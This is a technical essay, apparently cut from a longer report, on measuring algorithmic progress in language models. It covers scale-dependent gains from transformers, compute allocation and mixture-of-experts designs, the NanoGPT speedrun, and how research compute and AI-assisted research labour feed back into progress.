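The exact shortfall is uncertain. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the gain was 2.7× over the retro transformer and 5.9× over the LSTM. In at least one other experiment, the gains nearly multiplied. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added layer normalisation, rotary position encodings and FlashAttention to a plain transformer of about 50 million parameters. The three together gave a gain of 3.48×, close to the 3.65× product of their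 separate gains. This fits the car analogy fairly well, since they added new parts to an old design instead of putting old parts into a new one.

### Gains that grow with compute

An ablation at one loss level cannot show how a gain changes with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They fitted a power law, $L - 1.9 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$, to the best models at each compute budget from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards.

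| Method | $a$ | $\alpha$ | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improves noticeably more slowly. Because the scaling exponents differ, the transformer's gain over the LSTM depends on scale.

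To see by how much, let the old method's loss above the irreducible level be $a\,C^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's $a'\,C^{-\alpha'}$. The gain $f(C)$ is the factor by which the new method can cut the compute and still match the old one:

$$a\,C^{-\alpha} = a'\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\alpha'}.$$

Solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}.$$

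If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, but if the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For example, if $\alpha/\alpha' = 0.75$, the gain is proportional to $C^{0.25}$, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by $10^{0.25}$, or about 1.78. If developers use four times as much compute each year, the gain rises by 41% a year without any new discoveries.

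For the LSTM and the modern transformer, $\alpha/\alpha'$ is 0.72, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The formula starts from the old method's budget. If one starts from the new method's budget instead, the gain grows as $C^{\alpha'/\alpha-1}$, which is faster. Using the rounded coefficients above, the two versions compare as follows:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has it |
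|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 7× | 15× |
| $10^{18}$ | 26× | 91× |
| $10^{20}$ | 94× | 540× |
| $10^{22}$ | 340× | 3,200× |

At $10^{22}$ FLOP the two definitions differ almost tenfold, although both describe the same pair of curves. The paper's own totals seem to start from the new method's budget, because that version comes close to reproducing them and the other doesn't. (Rounding matters too. The table's formulas give values about 15% below the 7.9× and 29× that the paper reports within its tested range.)

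Translation systems from 2017 offer a rough outside check. Sanderson and colleagues compared figures from the paper that introduced the transformer. The base transformer needed $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to at least match a competing system that used $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, a gain of 23×. The larger transformer used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and performed about as well as an ensemble of networks that used $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, a gain of 52×. The gain is again larger at the larger budget, but these are only two comparisons with different competing systems, and ensembles use compute inefficiently.

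The retro and modern transformers' scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, differ only slightly, but by more than the statistical error of the fits. Taken at face value, this difference would raise the modern transformer's gain over the retro one by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, or roughly double it over seven orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements since 2017 as scale-invariant, which is a reasonable approximation because the difference is small compared with the LSTM's deficit. AdamW and plain gradient descent also had nearly equal exponents.

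### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change in their account involves no new component at all. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found two years later that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the older rule,

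$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}.$$

They put these values into the Chinchilla scaling law to predict the loss, and then calculated how little compute would reach the same loss with the best allocation. The ratio of the two budgets is

$$M(C) = 1.85 \times 10^{-20}\,C\left(\frac{28{,}738}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{20.34}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for finite model size, and the second is the penalty for finite data. Under Kaplan's rule, the data penalty shrinks very slowly, so it dominates at large compute budgets.

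| Budget (FLOP) | Gain from reallocating |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 2.6× |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0× |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7× |
| $10^{24}$ | 18× |

The old rule was almost exactly right at about $10^{19}$ FLOP but inaccurate at smaller and larger scales. Experiments near $10^{19}$ FLOP would therefore have shown no benefit from changing it.

The calculation assumes that developers followed one rule and then the other, but the researchers acknowledge that it's unclear what many developers did. DeepMind's Gopher suggests that actual practice was less extreme. Kaplan's rule would have given a model with Gopher's compute budget about 720 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion. Under the same scaling law, the gain from reallocating that budget is about 13× when starting from Kaplan's rule and about 4× when starting from Gopher's actual design.

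### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, and combined the gains.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
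| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The refinements include mixture-of-experts designs, for which the researchers took a factor of 2 from other papers, so the refinements they tested themselves contribute only about 1.3×.

A gain of 3,360× over eleven years is 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.8× a year used for the 22,000× estimate. The two totals differ by an unexplained factor of 6.5. The researchers left out better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), for which they found an estimate of 1.68×, and better data, for which they suggest at most 3×. Both figures are uncertain, but together they would account for most of this difference.

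The same calculation gives a much smaller gain for small models. At the loss a transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, the measured gain over an LSTM is 7.9×. After multiplying in the gains from mixture-of-experts designs, data and tokenizers, the researchers get only 76×. So a student with one graphics card has seen much less algorithmic progress since 2012 than a large AI company has.

The transformer became part of the fixed toolset in 2017. Dividing the reconstruction's total gain of 3,360× by the 352× from switching to the transformer leaves 9.5× for all later changes. That is about 1.5× a year over the six years to 2023, half the usual estimate of 3×. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the 9.5× comes from the Chinchilla reallocation, which developers can make only once. Small refinements to a stable set of methods therefore explain little of the measured progress, unless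 better data counts as one of them. Much of the progress usually credited to a steady stream of new ideas may have come from the transformer's advantage growing with compute.

### The reference method decides the rate

Scale-dependent gains cause a problem for the very notion of a yearly rate. Imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, one per year, each trained with 4.1 times as much compute as the one before and otherwise identical. Their gain over an LSTM is the product of two factors:

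$$G_{\text{LSTM}\to\text{MoE}}(C) = G_{\text{LSTM}\to\text{dense}}(C) \times G_{\text{dense}\to\text{MoE}}(C).$$

A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues treat the second factor, the gain over a dense transformer, as a constant 2, while the first grows with compute, by about 63% a year. These models therefore show rapid algorithmic progress when measured against an LSTM, but none when measured against a dense transformer.

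Both numbers are valid. The first, 63%, measures how much harder it would be each year for someone using LSTMs to keep up, but nobody is in that position, and a developer who already uses transformers gains nothing from it. A rate of algorithmic progress means little without its reference method, which is rarely given for regressions on published models. The data in those regressions start with the methods of 2012, so part of the progress attributed to the passage of time may be the transformer's growing advantage over methods that everyone had abandoned.

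### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. By the usual $6ND$ estimate, the largest transformer used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so the 2023 total relies on extrapolating the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the altered curve still passes through the loss measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, which corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8× to 2.6×. Changing the exponent but not the coefficient gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×, but those curves no longer match the measurements, so the narrower range is more useful.

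The scale-dependent changes remain the majority in all these variants. That conclusion is much safer than the 3,360× itself.

Tuning could still change the exponents. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and abandoned LSTMs before anyone did the same for them. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and found that an LSTM with one layer beat one with two at every size they tried. They also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, after it made the LSTM worse. Other settings might still let LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the transformer's gain. The measured gain could also be too small, because all the models read only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers probably have a larger advantage on longer texts, where an LSTM has to carry information through many more steps.

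Earlier research also gives some reason for caution. Several studies found that changing the architecture or the optimiser shifts a scaling law's coefficient but hardly affects its exponent, and according to some theories, the exponent depends mainly on the data. However, a 2021 study of speech data found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs.

Finally, the experiments cover only pretraining, on one dataset, with methods up to 2023. The September 2026 experiment with yearly recipes and corpora found that data mattered more than recipes, which experiments on a single dataset could not have detected. The results also don't apply directly to reasoning models. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from rewards, and small models seem to level off at much lower performance.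 But no one has measured how those gains vary with compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models at larger scales

The constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is probably the weakest entry in the reconstruction. In these models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Total parameters can therefore grow while active parameters and compute per token stay about the same.

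In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a joint scaling law to more than 280 dense and mixture-of-experts models and found that the compute savings from using experts grow with scale and with the number of experts. Clark and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that dense models would catch up beyond a certain size, but they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. The 2025 paper explains that the benefit of experts falls as the model gets larger if the amount of data is fixed, and rises with more data if the model size is fixed. Developers normally increase both, so measuring the net effect requires experiments that do the same.

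Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, had already challenged Clark's result by varying both the length of training and the size of the experts. They ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Their fitted law predicts that a mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the gain exceeds 40× above $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is far outside the range of their experiments.

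The most convincing evidence comes from *Towards Greater Leverage*, by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They trained over 300 models and measured how the gain over a dense model depends on the share of experts active for each token, the size of the experts, and the compute budget. Their main comparisons used budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Sparser models had larger gains, and each design's gain grew as a power of compute. The team predicted a gain of more than 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a design that activates 3.1% of its experts.

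They then tested the prediction at a much larger scale than the fitted runs. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute, reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. Both models were trained on many more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as commercial models often are, so the result applies most directly to such training.

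With the fitted coefficients, this design's gain is roughly 4.5× at $10^{20}$ FLOP and grows by a factor of about 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues also find that the gain grows with compute, but their estimate at the same budget is 20×, more than four times as large, and it grows by a factor of only about 1.15 per tenfold increase. Tian and colleagues' estimate is the better one for now because they confirmed their prediction with a direct comparison.

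Some of the designs in these experiments appeared only in 2024 or later, so replacing the factor of 2 in the 2023 reconstruction with 7 would overstate the gains, raising the total to about 11,800× and the scale-dependent share to 97%. The example of reference dependence also changes. With a gain that grows 1.26-fold per tenfold increase in compute, the series of identical models would show progress of about 15% a year against a dense transformer, instead of none.

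The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) considers when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents, which would limit how far the advantage of mixture-of-experts models can grow. Saving compute this way also requires memory, because all the experts have to be stored. In calculations by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best number of experts for a $10^{23}$ FLOP model is at least 32 on a machine with 640 GB of memory, 8 with 80 GB, and 1 (a dense model) with 24 GB.

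### Gains that shrink

Some improvements become less valuable at larger scales. Sanderson and colleagues divided innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which should help equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which should help mainly large models. They tested examples of both in transformers with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The compute-dependent examples were multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some computations between parts of the attention step, and sparse attention, which limits each token to drawing on only some of the earlier tokens.

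| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encodings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper presents the results as support for its categories, and the three changes it calls independent helped at both sizes. But their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, whereas a gain independent of scale would have stayed about the same. If that trend continued, little of the gain would remain in a model of a few billion parameters.

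It is not safe to assume that this continues, because the experiment used only two model sizes and stopped every run after 50,000 steps, less than a tenth of full training for this model. It may have measured how quickly models learn early in training. The figures for the dependent changes also look doubtful. The paper reports that both changes gave the larger model a lower final loss than the baseline, and by its own definition, a method that beats the baseline's loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1.

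The gain from data filtering may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Measuring a gain at one small scale therefore can't show whether the result is an underestimate, as with the transformer, or an overestimate.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much small improvements can achieve when the target never changes. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, as fast as they can, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest started from Karpathy's 2024 program for training the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

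| Date | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds, then 6.7 seconds |

METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast, an average gain of less than 5% per record. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, produced about 21× of the 31×. By origin, techniques taken directly from elsewhere accounted for 6.7×, adapted ones for 3.0× and newly invented ones for 1.6×. So much of the early progress came from updating an old program.

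By 2026 each further gain took a lot of work. djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three students took 0.6 seconds off the record in May after dozens of failed experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a separate track, which counts training steps instead of seconds, and reports that AI agents needed about 10,000 runs to lower the record there by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

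The 31-fold speedup in 22 months does not necessarily contradict the finding that small refinements explain little, because the contest measures time rather than FLOP. Many records came from using the chips better, which saves time but no FLOP. One upgrade of the PyTorch software library cut the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds, and another record came partly from noticing that one setting had had no effect on the compiled program for months. METR cites two analyses, one by Whitfill and one by Hans Gundlach, of the whole improvement since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the FLOP needed fell by only about 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

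That is close to the 1.5× a year left in the 2023 reconstruction after the switch to transformers, and to the 1.57× in the experiment with yearly recipes and corpora. The three estimates aren't strictly comparable, because they treat data differently and cover different years. Still, they are surprisingly close, and all put small-scale progress at about half the standard 3× a year when transformers are the reference.

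Some speedrun inventions carry over to larger models. The best example is Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the third record and was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the recent improvements in nanochat. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of the contest in 2025, reports that contestants had not yet published many of the newer tricks anywhere else.

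The largest recent jump may not carry over to larger models. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reports cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold gain is larger than that of all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. A small model in a very short run uses much of its training to learn which tokens tend to follow one another, so hints about these patterns help it a lot. A large model learns them early and can use most of its training for harder patterns. The gain from n-gram hints therefore probably shrinks as compute grows, but the contest can't show this because its target stays at 3.28.

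## How compute growth and algorithmic improvement drive each other

Scaling experiments measure how much a method helps once it has been found. Finding it also takes compute, usually far more than a speedrun entry needs, and better methods in turn affect how much compute companies buy. Compute growth and algorithmic improvement therefore form a feedback loop, but the evidence for some parts of the loop is much stronger than for others.

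### Most research compute goes to experiments

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These other uses are experimental compute in a broad sense, though some of them did not test new ideas.

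The estimate starts from investor documents that listed $3 billion of spending on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. The final runs came to about $500 million, mostly for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. The 90% figure is approximate because the documents included projections for the last months of 2024. But experiments would still be the majority if the final runs had cost four times as much.

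*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because of failed jobs and idle chips, so their share of operations is probably lower than their share of spending. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the efficiency of its final runs, their 90% of the spending would buy 82% of the FLOP.

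### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the operations in all the training runs reported in the original paper. The most valuable of these innovations, the transformer, took relatively little compute to develop, at about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or roughly 1/15,000 of what DeepMind later used to train Chinchilla.

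Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute. Many of these produce the same result as the method they replaced, but faster or with less memory, so a few passes through a model are enough to check them. They can still require a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's memory across many chips, required a cluster about as powerful as 50 H100s.

Among the other 27 innovations, compute per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Compute per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more, not just getting cheaper chips. Compute for final training runs grew faster still. If it grows 4× a year, experiments like these become about ten times smaller relative to final training runs over five years. If total experimental compute also grows 4× a year, there is enough for about 1.6 times as many of these experiments each year,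 with each one 2.5 times as large.

Barnett also estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap at GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is weaker evidence against the link from compute to algorithms than it looks, because the count gives every innovation the same weight, whatever its gain, and omits failed ideas and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with less compute would also have used it more carefully. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, more than Chinchilla's entire training run.

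The size of experiments matters because small ones may not reveal improvements that help at scale, such as Chinchilla's allocation of compute. Forethought adds that large gains are easier to recognise. A new method competes with one that researchers have tuned for years, so a clumsy first version may lose if its advantage is small, whereas even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale.

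Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that methods of this kind account for perhaps 99% of past gains, which gives companies with a lot of compute a large research advantage. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can now do fewer runs at frontier scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Josephson concedes a lot here, because if mid-sized experiments are enough, researchers need more compute over time, but their experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest training runs.

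DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to both sides. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, and V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek made up for much of the difference with better methods. But Josephson points out that the most important of these methods, such as V3's mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale.

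### Whether researchers can replace compute

A company short of compute could hire more people to design better experiments and choose among them more carefully. How far this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute $K$ and labour $L$ into research effort $F$ with a standard formula from economics:

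$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits research effort. Suppose both start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With $\sigma = 2.58$, research effort grows about 35-fold. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it nearly doubles, and adding more labour could never raise it beyond double.

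Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the first regression gives $\sigma = 2.58$.

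The second regression assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The resulting estimate is $-0.10$. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

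The data are not enough to determine which regression is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This ratio doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding that experiments took 90% of the total, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's accounts put research and training in separate categories, and Epoch AI found that final runs made up only a small part of the training category.

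An incorrect ratio of research compute to training compute would do no harm by itself if the ratio stayed constant. But if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, which leaves the second regression with almost no variation to use. The ratio almost certainly changed in 2025. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's 2025 newsletter on GPT-5's training compute.

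The first regression isn't very robust either. With a different method of calculating compute prices, $\sigma$ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. Barnett's figures give some reason to doubt the extreme version of the second model, since the compute used in published experiments that introduced new methods did not grow in step with frontier training. But the figures don't show how much compute it took to confirm those methods at scale.

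### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the case where experimental compute is the only constraint on research. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, the factor that turns training compute into effective compute, and let $E$ be experimental compute. They assume that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}.$$

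The constant $\theta$ only sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to more experimental compute, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further proportional gains get harder to find. Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth.

Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

$$g_A = \theta\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

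Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how that rate changes:

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{dg_A}{dt} = \lambda\,g_E - \beta\,g_A.$$

If algorithms improve too fast for the growth in experimental compute, the right-hand side is negative and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. It settles where the right-hand side is zero:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

Algorithms improve at a constant rate only while experimental compute keeps growing. If that compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but at a rate that would fall towards zero.

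Suppose that algorithms improve 3.5× a year while compute grows 4×. Then

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 4} \approx 0.9,$$

and a slowdown in compute slows algorithms as well:

| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.5× | 14× |
| 3× | 2.7× | 8.1× |
| 2× | 1.9× | 3.7× |

If compute growth and algorithmic improvement were independent, the last row would give 2× times 3.5×, or 7×. The table assumes that experimental and training compute grow at the same rate. It also leaves out the transition between rates, which, according to the paper, should take months while compute grows this fast.

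The figure of 3.5× is derived from METR's time horizon, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3× a year. Within model families, the horizon rises with the 0.454th power of training compute, so that pace requires effective compute to grow about 14× a year. Actual training compute grew nearly 4× a year, which leaves about 3.5× for algorithmic improvement. The 95% interval for that figure is 1.9× to 37×, so the answer in the last row is also uncertain. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, algorithms could improve by anywhere from 1.4× to 6× a year.

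A larger problem is that dividing one steady growth rate by another gives a number whether or not the first depends on the second. Staff numbers and spending on data also grew steadily over these years, so the ratio of 0.9 measures the effect of compute only if the model is right.

The paper tests a different part of the argument, the power law relating time horizon to effective compute. If it holds, models that share the same methods should lie on a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, and every family should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little data for their size. The line flattened somewhat at the top. This is decent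 evidence for a power law over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families, and one of them is Llama 3.1, with its unexplained shallow slope on the capability scale. The test doesn't show that experimental compute drives algorithmic improvement, because other models of research would fit the same lines.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past compute growth continues. At 80% reliability, that milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI models approach them after the slowdown has begun. If the returns to compute keep diminishing at the rate suggested by the flattening line, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed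 by seven years instead of two.

All this assumes that labour never limits progress, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing the research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, giving labour two thirds of the weight and assuming that staff numbers grow 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Much of that slowdown comes directly from smaller training runs. With the same figures and compute initially growing 4× a year, algorithmic progress itself slows by only about 30%.

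### From better models to more compute

Better algorithms can in turn lead companies to buy more compute. Amodei, quoted by Josephson, argues that more intelligent systems are so valuable that an efficiency gain makes companies spend "more, not less, on training models". But a company that can get the same model for a third of the price might instead keep the savings.

Which of these happens depends on demand. Suppose better methods make a unit of effective compute three times cheaper, and a 1% fall in its price makes companies want $\eta$ percent more of it. They then buy $3^{\eta}$ times as much at a third of the price, so spending changes by a factor of

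$$\frac{3^{\eta}}{3} = 3^{\eta-1}.$$

Spending rises by 73% if $\eta = 1.5$ and falls by 42% if $\eta = 0.5$. Amodei is in effect claiming that $\eta$ is above 1.

AI companies' revenue and spending have risen along with capability. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at 8× a year in 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

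The loop would produce this result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms. Larger training runs also made the models better, and investors paid for much of the compute in expectation of future revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds little direct evidence on how strongly the economy or company budgets respond to a given rise in capability.

GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to Amodei's argument, at least for a single training run, because reasoning techniques let OpenAI train it with less compute than its predecessor. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training works as well as spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the older post-training. But OpenAI spent more on R&D compute overall, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.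 OpenAI didn't attempt a larger run partly because it was short of time and experimental compute.

Easy copying could weaken the incentive to invest. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a follower can reproduce the result for much less. They looked for signs of copying in companies' budgets, since followers should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, with a higher share of its spending going to final training runs, but Z.ai doesn't.

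The link also has physical and financial limits. Investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks accelerating it further would require dramatic economic changes. At that level of investment, even a very profitable algorithmic improvement might not bring much more compute.

### AI systems as research labour

Better models can also speed up research directly by doing some of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, gives a way to measure the strength of this feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% rise in an input raises the output by 2%. In the paper, $C$ stands for capability (in the equations above it stood for compute), and $\dot A$ stands for the rate of algorithmic improvement.

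If algorithms improve by 1%, capability rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent. Each percent of capability then speeds up algorithmic improvement by $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ percent. Existing algorithms also affect how easily researchers find new ones, with or without AI help, which adds another term. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

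The first term is normally below 1, because improvements get harder to find. For practical use, the paper rearranges the condition into three factors, with $R$ for total research effort:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

1. The return to research, $g_A/g_R$, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at 3× a year, so the ratio is 1.
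2. The response of capability to algorithms, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is about 6.5. This means that a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The response of research effort to capability, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the unknown. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Each additional index point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

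The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of $4^{1/16} = 1.09$ per point. The true average over this period was probably lower, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and labour is only one input to research.

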